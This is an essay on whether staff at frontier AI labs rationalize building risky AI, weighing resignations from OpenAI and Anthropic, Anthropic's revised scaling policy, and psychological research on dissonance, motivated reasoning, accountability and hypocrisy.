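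不懂经 also relays his description of Anthropic's internal culture. Staff wrote essays to argue with one another, called themselves ants, and were willing to take less interesting, lower-status jobs if the mission required it. Two sufficiently polite people could have a friendly conversation in which one told the other that they were about to destroy the world, and then end the Zoom call. The essay expresses doubt that such conversations changed what anyone did next. That seems too strong, because Anthropic later delayed a training run, but open debate can plainly continue for a long time alongside the work being debated.

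### Wu on two reasons for the same race

Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, part of that time on its superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI systems that are smarter than people following human wishes. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In 不懂经's account of his interview, he says the two companies justified themselves in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI emphasized the enormous benefits of AI, which required playing down the most extreme risks somewhat. Anthropic emphasized the risks, but needed a story in which its competitors were evil. In that story, OpenAI and China were irresponsible, so Anthropic had to push the race forward.

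In Festinger's terms, OpenAI gave the alarming belief less weight, while Anthropic added a reason for continuing. If people at two companies hold such different beliefs and do much the same thing, their beliefs may not be driving them. Competition for customers and investors could push both companies to continue, and each could then find a justification that suits its staff.

Wu's comparison also has an innocent reading, since different beliefs can lead to the same decision. Someone who expects huge benefits from AI has a reason to build it quickly, and someone who distrusts the other builders has a separate reason to stay ahead of them. The comparison would be much better evidence if one of the companies had changed its beliefs and carried on regardless. Anthropic's changing reasons for its pace come closer to that than anything in Wu's account.

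Coxon, Wu and Shaya Zarkesh all say that Anthropic has come to think too badly of its rivals. Coxon and Wu had also worked at OpenAI, so they had some basis for comparison. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent reports would be, because former lab employees are a small group who know each other and read each other's posts.

### Robinson and the next launch

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He complained that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'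 tech culture*).

Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

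A rough calculation supports the first point. If each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, over 12 launches and 87% over 40. This is tolerable as long as the company survives each failure and learns from it, but not once a single failure could be irreversible. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson therefore wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

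Robinson and his colleagues were so busy with launches that they had little time even to consider fundamental changes. The ethics workers Ali and Christin studied had the same trouble with launch schedules, years earlier and at other companies. Wilson said something similar about the months before the first atomic test. A tight schedule can keep people from acting on a danger they fully acknowledge, whether or not they feel guilty. Vaughan's normalization of deviance may also apply if each failure that OpenAI fixes makes the next release seem more acceptable, though Robinson himself argues that the failures are growing.

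### Sharma, Vendrov and the discomfort of staying

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, which worked on preventing misuse of its models. He resigned in February 2026. In a letter he shared with colleagues, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). He said he had seen this in himself and in the organization, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026).

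Sharma's letter comes as close to describing cognitive dissonance as almost any public statement from a frontier lab. He says that conduct did not match values, his own included, and announces that he is leaving, which is one of the ways Festinger said people reduce dissonance. The letter is evidence that he felt a conflict, but he gives no examples, so a reader cannot tell whether he meant a dangerous release, a neglected friendship or long hours. He also writes that the world is in peril from a whole series of connected crises, not only from AI, and that he hopes to study poetry.

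Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic after one of its founders reassured him about Washington. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), he writes of a "fear-greed complex that paralyzed me" at the company three years earlier. When he returned to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026, he found the same state of mind everywhere and left after two weeks. He writes that people there were worried, kept checking their phones, and were "hardly thinking at all".

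Vendrov does not sound like someone who had made peace with the job. Festinger thought that people try to reduce this kind of discomfort, but Vendrov remembers being stuck between two strong motives, neither of which weakened. Greed also deserves more attention than it gets in the four explanations. Someone who fears a technology and hopes to get rich from it has an ordinary conflict of interest, which may need no further theory.

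Most of Vendrov's essay is about Anthropic, which he argues is set up to accumulate power as long as its people can still be seen as the good guys, or at least as no worse than OpenAI's Sam Altman. He says they want to look good to themselves, one another, thinkers they admire and later historians, rather than to put on a show for outsiders, and that they make serious sacrifices for it. He also believes that many individuals there wholeheartedly pursue the good. But he thinks a large organization cannot coordinate on anything as complicated as what is actually good, so it settles for looking good, which is simple and which everyone can check.

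If Vendrov is right, Anthropic holds itself to a relative standard. A company that only needs to be better than its rivals can take more risk whenever they do, while its staff still feel responsible by comparison. Bandura called this advantageous comparison. But Vendrov's theory is hard to refute, because he can explain a reckless decision as a search for power and an expensive precaution as a wish to look good. A precaution that Anthropic took in secret, at great expense, would be evidence against his theory, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

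Distress is also weaker evidence of dissonance than it seems. In September 2026 the Financial Times described mental strain at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported that several employees had gone on leave because of the strain. These employees evaluate models that others have built, so they had contributed little or nothing to the danger and had little conduct of their own to justify. A distressed lab researcher may likewise be afraid of AI without feeling any conflict about helping to build it.

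### How the accounts match the explanations

| Account | What it describes | Fits best with | Fits badly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, at first | Leaving strategy and philosophy to others | Displacement of responsibility | Self-justification, since he had little fear to reduce |
| Coxon, later | Feeling safer by staying close to the work | None of the four | Lowering the estimate, since his fear grew |
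| Wu on OpenAI | Stressing benefits and playing down extreme risks | Self-justification | Diffusion of responsibility, which needs no such story |
| Wu on Anthropic | Stressing the danger and distrusting rivals | Self-justification by adding reasons, or a considered choice | Lowering the estimate |
| Robinson | Having no time between launches for basic questions | Organizational pressure, close to Vaughan's account of NASA | Self-justification, which would be unnecessary |
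| Sharma | Finding it hard to act on his values | Cognitive dissonance, which he ended by quitting | Diffusion of responsibility, since he included himself |
| Vendrov | Being paralyzed by fear and greed | A conflict of interest, or dissonance that found no relief | Any explanation that predicts calm |

Moral licensing does not appear in the table. Among former lab staff, Zarkesh's letter and Daniel Kokotajlo's phrase "moral debt" come closest to it, but neither describes a feeling of having earned the right to take risks. Its absence is weak evidence that licensing does not occur, because people with moral credentials would see nothing wrong in their conduct and have nothing to report. Diffusion of responsibility can also go unnoticed, as it did among the students in the seizure experiment. Testimony is a reasonable way to learn about discomfort, but it is unlikely to reveal influences that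 people do not notice.

None of these five people says he lowered his own estimate of extinction risk to feel better. Wu comes closest, saying that OpenAI played down extreme risks, but he is describing what the company emphasized, not his own estimate.

### Does concern fall with time on the job?

If self-justification leads lab employees to reduce dissonance by lowering their risk estimates, those who have been there longest should be the least concerned. Researchers could test this quantitatively. Samuel Marks has remarked that senior staff worry more, which suggests the opposite.

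Other accounts from inside the labs support his. Coxon wrote in the thread that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Some have begun to speak publicly. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted a few hours before Coxon's resignation: "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He added that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that racing toward models that build better versions of themselves is risky. Fortune (2026) reported that he favors voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies.

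These remarks fit poorly with the idea that long service makes people complacent. But they come from a few individuals, and even a survey of every employee could easily give the wrong answer, for several reasons.

Seniority and tenure are different, since a famous scientist can join a company at the top and an engineer can spend years near the bottom. Senior staff also see test results and plans that others don't. This knowledge may make them more concerned, even if time at the company alone makes them less so. Tenure at these companies also varies little. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI, so beliefs there have had little time to drift, and few people have stayed long enough for any drift to be measured.

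Growing concern about AI can also hide self-justification. Suppose that new models raise everyone's estimate of the risk by three percentage points a year, while the wish to feel better about the job lowers an employee's estimate by one point a year. After three years, an employee who started at 10% would be at 16%, and a similar person outside the lab would be at 19%. The employee would be more worried than before and would sincerely deny any complacency, and nobody could detect the self-justification without comparing the two people.

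Differences between groups of recruits could bias a survey in the same direction. For example, Anthropic's early employees, most of them from the AI safety community, might have put the risk at 20% when they joined and at 15% now, while this year's recruits start at 5%. In a survey, the veterans would appear three times as worried as the newcomers, even though every veteran had become less worried. Marks's observation would then be accurate but still compatible with the theory it seems to refute.

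Resignations could create the opposite mistake. Fortune (2024) reported that after a series of departures from OpenAI, including Wu's, the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. Suppose half of a group of 30 had put the risk at 20% and half at 5%, for an average of 12.5%. If 14 of the more worried half left, the average among the remaining 16 would be about 6%. Concern would seem to have halved with time on the job even though nobody had changed their mind.

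A study that follows employees and similar outsiders over several years, like the one suggested earlier for self-justification, would avoid these mistakes if it kept track of people who leave. It would also need far fewer participants than a single survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two averages, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 16 × (SD / difference)²

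SD (standard deviation) measures how widely people's answers vary. In the example above, employees and outsiders end up three points apart. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, a single survey needs 16 × (15/3)², or 400 people in each group. Changes in one person's estimate should vary less, because someone who starts out very worried will probably still be fairly worried later. If these changes have a standard deviation of five points, about 45 people in each group are enough.

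No lab has published such a study. Until one does, Marks's remark is a reason to doubt that senior staff usually respond by lowering their risk estimates, though it is far from enough to rule that out for everyone. The study should also cover whether people think their own work raises or lowers the risk, since that belief could change while their estimate stays the same.

### Who speaks, and when

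Coxon, Wu, Robinson, Sharma and Vendrov have all left the companies they describe. If self-justification works well, the people who rely on it stay and have no resignation to explain, so public accounts come mostly from people for whom it failed or was never needed. An explanation such as self-justification could therefore be correct for most of the staff at a frontier lab and still be nearly absent from these accounts.

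Much of what people say after leaving is also about others. Wu describes how two companies justified themselves, and Coxon describes what OpenAI staff had failed to take in. Such observations can be accurate, since colleagues sometimes notice what people cannot see in themselves. But the first-person evidence is limited to Coxon's early willingness to leave strategy to others, Sharma's admission about himself, Robinson's crowded schedule and Vendrov's paralysis.

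People may want to justify leaving a company, just as they may want to justify staying. Coxon cites the loss of his unvested Anthropic stock as a sign that he had nothing to gain from promoting the company. It is a good sign, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. But Aronson and Mills's initiation experiment suggests that this sacrifice should make him value his decision more. Anyone who uses dissonance theory to discount what employees say should therefore discount what he says for the same reason.

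Public resignations can also bring rewards. Landymore remarks that they are fairly often self-exonerating advertisements for the person leaving or for a new company. The researcher Matias (2026) responded to Robinson's essay the same day by calling him one of the wisest and most principled people he knew. The praise may be entirely deserved, and nothing suggests that Robinson wrote the essay to get it. But a person deciding how to describe the last three years would know which account friends are likely to admire.

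Memory also makes these accounts tidier. Coxon's places the turning point in one conversation about the coming year, but doubts usually build up unevenly, and people pick out the decisive moment later. Zarkesh's views shifted considerably in the months after leaving Anthropic, so some of the reasons in the letter are newer than the decision. Vendrov is unusually open about this. He subtitles his essay "an attempt to narrativize" and says he is imagining its founding scene, in which Anthropic's future founders sit in a dusty tent at a desert gathering in 2020 and decide that nobody else can do it. He joined two years later and is guessing how they felt.

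People who stay in their jobs speak under different pressures. The interviewer who questioned 40 developers in 2022 expected them to fear their employers. To protect them, the interviewer avoided work email, held most of the conversations outside office hours and told participants not to discuss specific companies. Staff of frontier labs who post under their own names have no such protection. Bot Mutiny notes that Robinson's resignation followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whatever the facts, those reports gave other employees reason to wonder how much they could safely say.

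Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that elite researchers are leading a revolt within their own companies. They risk less by speaking out than a junior engineer who needs a visa, because their lab would struggle to replace them and a rival would probably hire them quickly. The employees the public hears from are therefore likely to be more senior, more secure and perhaps more worried than the rest. This could produce the pattern Marks describes even if seniority had no effect on what people believe. Anonymous interviews about extinction with ordinary staff at frontier labs would help settle this.

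## How to tell rationalization from reasoning

"If we stop, someone less careful will build it first" may be the reason a researcher works at a frontier lab, or it may be an excuse the researcher found after deciding to stay. The wording is the same either way. Most of the dispute over lab staff is about whether it is an excuse, as critics think, or a reason, as the staff believe.

A rationalization is a justification that did not produce the conduct it defends, and refuting it would not change that conduct. Outsiders cannot observe what produced a person's decision, but they can sometimes observe whether the person's conduct changes when the justification fails.

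### What people can talk themselves into

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), gives the standard account. It distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it is, from people who want a particular answer. Both try to be rational, but the second group searches memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and doesn't notice that the search is one-sided. Students who hope to do well at university, for example, may remember their past successes more readily than their failures, then work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. If they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have argued for it just as sincerely.

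According to Kunda, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", because they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When the contrary arguments are strong, they often give up the belief they wanted. This limit does little to restrain estimates of extinction risk, because few facts could yet force a hopeful lab employee or a gloomy critic to change their mind.

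Kunda also describes an objection from the 1970s that prior beliefs could explain every experiment that seemed to show motivated reasoning. A student who usually gets good marks has reason to blame the exam for one bad mark, even without any wish to feel clever. Someone who joined Anthropic already convinced that careful people should lead will interpret new events according to that belief, whatever the salary. To separate the effect of a motive from that of prior beliefs, an experimenter has to assign the motive at random.

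According to Kunda's review, people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others, but in the experiments this helped only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. This is discouraging for anyone who interviews lab staff, because an employee who first has to explain the job to a reporter after three years at the lab has already seen most of the evidence.

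### Both sides of the same lawsuit

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. The experimenters randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, which gave each a motive to favor their own side. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and predicted what a judge had awarded after reading those pages. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took.

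In the group's earlier experiments with this case, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. The students earned money or points toward their grade for an accurate guess, so they had a reason to be honest. Prior beliefs don't explain the gap, because the students were randomly assigned to sides and so the two sides began with the same beliefs on average.

In one of the earlier experiments, the two sides' predictions were much closer when participants read the case before learning which side they would take. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, with people who already know they are the plaintiff reading the testimony as a plaintiff would.

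By this logic, a researcher who studied the arguments about AI risk for years before applying to a lab should be less biased than one who first heard them from colleagues there. But this protection wears off, because the researcher has to judge new evidence about AI while employed there.

*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. About half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 96% of the pairs that listed weaknesses settled, compared with 65% of the rest. The instructions warned that people often overlook such weaknesses, so some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. In earlier work, just telling people about the bias had no effect, because people expected their opponent to be biased but seemed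 to think they were immune themselves.

Babcock and Loewenstein found the same bias among professionals, in contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, write that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client. Doctors show the same blind spot about gifts and sales visits from drug companies. In a 2001 survey of hospital residents by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% said this marketing did not affect what they prescribed, but only 16% thought other doctors were unaffected.

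Lab employees have more at stake than students who stand to gain a few points toward a grade, and for much longer. It would be surprising if they were free of a bias that students developed while reading 27 pages. But some plaintiffs do have the better case, and a lab employee's conclusion can likewise be correct even when it serves their interests.

### How much an employee's word is worth

The earlier example of an employee who defends the company can be made more general. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that staying at a certain lab is right. Employees there would defend staying with probability 0.95 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, and otherwise they would say that it is wrong. After hearing one defense, the listener should think the chance that staying is right is:

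0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

The defense raises the listener's confidence only from 50% to 54%. Ten defenses would raise it to about 85% if the employees had reached their views independently. But they share an employer and talk to each other every day, so ten defenses may be little stronger as evidence than one.

An employee who says that staying is wrong gives a listener much more information than one who defends staying. The probability of an employee saying this is 0.05 if staying is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so a listener who was 50% confident that staying is right should drop to 20%. It would take about eight independent defenses of staying to cancel one such statement.

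This holds for an employee the listener picks at random, but reporters look for dissenters. In a company with 5,000 employees, about 250 would object even if staying were right, and about 1,000 would object if it were wrong. A single resignation in protest is therefore weak evidence, and the listener needs to know how many employees object.

Listeners should discount the claims of critics with a stake in their position in the same way. If a campaigner would condemn lab work with probability 0.95 when it is wrong and 0.8 when it is right, the condemnation should lower a listener's probability that the work is right only from 50% to 46%. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan writes that even expert scientists sometimes evaluate evidence to suit their wishes, and warns that we may notice this only in people who disagree with us.

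Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a technical staff member at OpenAI, who compared an explosion in AI's intelligence to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI does not pay Gao to say this, but a coordinated slowdown would also hold back its rivals, so asking for one is less against the company's interest than asking it to stop alone.

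All these are reasons to give testimony less weight, but they don't weaken the argument itself. They matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, such as how carefully a lab tests its models before anyone outside the lab has seen them.

### Four tests

One sign of rationalization is that a conclusion survives the loss of its original reason. Nearly all the Los Alamos scientists kept working after Germany surrendered. Anthropic's work also continued as its early restraint about pushing the frontier disappeared. This test can be unfair, because a person with three good reasons for a job should not quit after losing one. It is more informative when the person had called the lost reason decisive, and when the replacement appeared only afterward.

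**Did people write down conditions for quitting, and keep to them?** Joe Carlsmith named some when he joined Anthropic. Outsiders could roughly check whether the job has kept him from writing publicly, but only he can tell whether he has come to see joining as a mistake. Dario Amodei gave a condition in November 2026 that also depends on private belief. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a condition gives little protection against motivated reasoning, which works by changing beliefs. A test result or a date would be a better trigger.

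**Do views shift on joining or leaving?** The public evidence is thin and mixed. Carlsmith's fears predate his job at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon's grew while he was still employed, whereas Shaya Zarkesh recognized their motivated reasoning only after leaving. People often resign because their views have changed, so a shift just before they leave doesn't show that they had been rationalizing. A shift in the months after they leave is more suspicious, since their personal stake has changed much more than the technology has. But former employees also meet new people and hear new arguments, as Zarkesh did, and these could explain the shift.

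**Do disinterested people find the reasons persuasive?** One frequent critic of Anthropic mostly accepted Evan Hubinger's defense of its work with US intelligence and defense agencies. But when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". He was judging the company's sincerity, and the proposal could be sound even if he is right.

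Passing this last test is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems. Kunda argues that people who want a particular conclusion already look for an argument that would convince a neutral observer, so a good rationalization should pass, and failing is more informative than passing. It is also hard to find judges who know enough about frontier labs but have never worked for one, taken money from one or campaigned against one.

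### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case for the second test involves a company rather than a person. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. In a footnote on measuring risk, it added that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

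Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the general promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The danger levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But these tests could not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower studies finished.
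- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The announcement cites a report by the research organization RAND, which says that the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

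Some of the promise remains. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it will also delay if all its competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this is not a commitment, since any company can do the same.

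The timing looks bad because Anthropic withdrew the promise before facing the situation the new policy describes, in which a careful company pauses and reckless ones race ahead. The policy itself concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also says it recognized in 2023 that one company would struggle to provide the later safeguards alone, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. It therefore knew about the difficulty before 2026, though the lack of government help was new. The 2023 footnote had also rejected a similar appeal to what other companies were doing.

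But the company's reasons are partly based on developments since 2023 that outsiders can check, such as the lack of federal regulation. Anthropic announced the change openly and listed where its original plan had failed. It had also put the next level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, as the old policy required. A company that only wanted an excuse could have kept the promise and defined the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. Anthropic says it considered this and decided it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

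Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. The company fails the narrow test of whether it kept its written condition, which shows that the promise did not bind it. But a bad promise is worth dropping, and the argument about reckless rivals may be correct.

A better test would be a situation where Anthropic's own argument favors stopping. Fear of reckless rivals is no reason to hurry when they are far behind, and Anthropic accepts this in its new policy. If it had a clear lead and kept going without showing that its model was safe, the argument would look like an excuse. Unfortunately, Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence of a lead is clear enough.

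The delay Amodei announced in November is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down when nothing forces it to. Ortutay reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks without any specific incident prompting it. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news, at a time of growing criticism from the AI safety community. If the delay pleased both investors and critics, it is little evidence of what the company would do when caution would hurt its interests. In September, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

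### A study that could settle it

The follow-up study described earlier would show whether risk estimates drift on the job. Detecting rationalization would require collecting estimates before people have a stake, as in the version of the lawsuit experiment where participants read the case before learning which side they were on.

Researchers could recruit applicants to two frontier labs, A and B, and question them before either lab decides whom to hire. Each applicant would say which lab is safer and whether working there makes extinction more or less likely. They would also rank their reasons, list the weaknesses in their own view and write down what would make them quit. An independent archive would keep the answers so that nobody could revise them. The researchers would then ask everyone the same questions every six months, including people who had left the labs. They would pay most attention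 to applicants who only just got the job or only just missed it, because luck largely separates these two groups.

The study needs two labs because new employees may also change their minds because of what they learn on the job. Suppose half the applicants think lab A is safer than lab B. A year later, 70% of those A hired think so, but only 30% of those B hired. They can't all be right, but each group might just know more about its own lab's precautions, so the researchers should then give everyone the same file on both labs. If the gap closed, missing information probably caused it. If it remained, the two groups would resemble the plaintiffs and defendants who read the same 27 pages.

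The written conditions for quitting would test the other half of the definition. Judges who did not know where each person worked would decide whether that person's conditions had been met. Suppose 10% of employees whose conditions had not been met left each year. If 12% of those whose conditions had been met left, employees' stated reasons for staying would seem to have had little effect on whether they stayed. If 50% left, the reasons would have mattered a great deal. Writing down a condition might itself make people keep to it, so a comparison group should skip that question.

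Even this study could only describe lab staff as a group, not show whether any one person was rationalizing. It would also require two rival companies to share hiring records with outsiders. An easier start would be to look at old job applications, in which many candidates presumably explained why they wanted to work at a lab. However, applicants have their own motive for giving flattering answers.

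## Whether making responsibility personal changes behavior

If researchers at frontier labs keep building risky AI partly because nobody there feels personally responsible, making particular people feel responsible should change what they do. Psychologists have tried several ways of doing this, mostly with students, and some AI researchers have tried other ways on their own employers.

The simplest way to make responsibility personal is to ask someone directly. For *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Thomas Moriarty staged thefts on a New York beach. One member of his team left a radio on a blanket beside a stranger and walked away, and another took it. Of the strangers who had been asked to watch the radio, 19 of 20 tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of 20 who hadn't been asked.

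A lab could imitate this by naming one employee who must halt a training run if a test gives a certain result. But that employee would have to stop colleagues and would need the authority to do it, while the stranger on the beach only had to confront a thief.

### Accountability and better excuses

Organizations more often make people explain their decisions to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that only a narrow kind of accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically. Other kinds lead people to say what the audience wants to hear, or to defend what they have already done:

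| | More careful thinking | Conformity or better excuses |
|---|---|---|
| When people learn that they must explain themselves | Before they form an opinion | After they have committed themselves |
| What they know of the audience's views | Nothing | What the audience wants to hear |
| What the audience judges | How they reached the decision | How it turned out |
| What the audience is like | Well informed and interested in accuracy | Poorly informed, or attached to one answer |
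| Whether the audience has a right to ask | Yes | It seems to be prying |

In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, some students expected to explain their political views to another person. Those who knew that person's opinions shifted their own toward them, while those who didn't gave more thought to both sides. Other students learned only after stating their views that they would have to justify them, and they put their effort into defending what they had said.

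Careful thinking doesn't always improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave too much weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything the experimenter had told them.

An executive who explains a new model to investors is in nearly the worst position in the table. The company has already paid for the training, the executive knows what the investors hope to hear, and the investors will judge the result. An outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is a better audience because it is well informed and wants an accurate answer. But a company that calls in an evaluator after training already has a model to defend. Lerner and Tetlock's evidence suggests that executives should know before training starts that they will have to explain to outsiders how they reached the decision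 to release.

This kind of accountability would work against both diffusion of responsibility and motivated reasoning. But nobody has tested it on a frontier lab's decisions, and most of the experiments asked students for judgments that had no consequences.

### Reminding people of what they preach

In hypocrisy experiments, people publicly recommend a behavior and then recall times they failed to do it themselves. In theory, they can't explain the conflict away because they have just endorsed the behavior, so psychologists expect them to reduce the dissonance by behaving better.

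Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues (1994) tested this with 72 sexually active students in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*. Some students recorded a speech urging teenagers to use condoms and then listed occasions when they hadn't used one. Others did only one of these things, and a fourth group just read the information. At the end, each student received $4 and could buy condoms for 10 cents apiece with nobody watching:

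| What the students did | Bought condoms |
|---|---|
| Gave the speech and recalled their own failures | 83% |
| Only recalled their failures | 50% |
| Only gave the speech | 33% |
| Only read the information | 44% |

Each group had only 18 students, so these percentages are imprecise. The top two rows represent 15 students and 9 students. If the speech added nothing to the reminder, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear by chance about one time in 13.

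A 1992 study by Chris Ann Dickerson, Aronson and two colleagues found a similar pattern among 80 women at a California university's swimming pool during a drought. Women who both signed a poster calling for shorter showers and answered questions about their own wasteful habits then showered for about 220 seconds on average. The average was about 300 seconds for women who did neither and roughly 250 for those who did only one, so the combination had only a small advantage over a simple reminder.

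Another of Stone's experiments is more relevant to AI researchers. In *When Exemplification Fails* (Stone, Wiegand and colleagues, 1997), when students who had gone through the hypocrisy procedure could either buy condoms or donate to a homeless shelter, 78% bought condoms and 13% donated. When donating was the only option, 83% did so. People preferred to correct the failing itself, but most would do an unrelated good deed if they couldn't correct it.

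At a frontier lab, correcting the failing might mean refusing to work on the next model, a much bigger sacrifice than spending 10 cents. A researcher who felt like a hypocrite could more easily donate to charity or spend an extra day a week on safety work, and would feel better without changing the lab's plans. The hypocrisy experiments are also as small as the older dissonance studies that Sleegers and colleagues criticized, so a large replication might find a much smaller effect. No one has published a hypocrisy experiment with AI lab staff.

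### Signing at the top of the form

A simpler method seemed to work even better for a time. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form rather than after. In their field study of 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed last, although a higher figure could raise their premiums. Government agencies adopted the idea.

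The same researchers later joined Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans to try to repeat it. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020) reports no effect in five variations with 4,559 participants, or in an exact repetition of one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. In 2021 the statistics blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the data showed almost equal numbers of customers driving every distance up to 50,000 miles and none driving farther, a pattern real drivers would never produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

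Other pledges may still have some effect. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025), Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who could cheat on taxes in a game played for real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while the other eleven had no clear effect. Experts could not predict which oath would work best.

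A lab could require a named executive to sign each safety report, which would at least make it harder to claim later that nobody had made the decision. The research gives little reason to expect the signature to improve the decision, though. An oath can deter people from lying, but an executive who has come to believe that the model is safe can sign sincerely.

### What lab employees have asked for together

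AI employees have tried to make responsibility personal mainly by writing open letters. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk, and asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers called the company reckless but gave few details, although people bound by confidentiality could have given few.

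The "right to warn" letter sought to reduce the risks of speaking out. OpenAI had stopped enforcing its ban on criticism by former staff a few weeks earlier, after Vox reported on it. California has since required large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel much like the one the signers wanted. That changed the rules, but there is no evidence that the letter changed any decision about a model.

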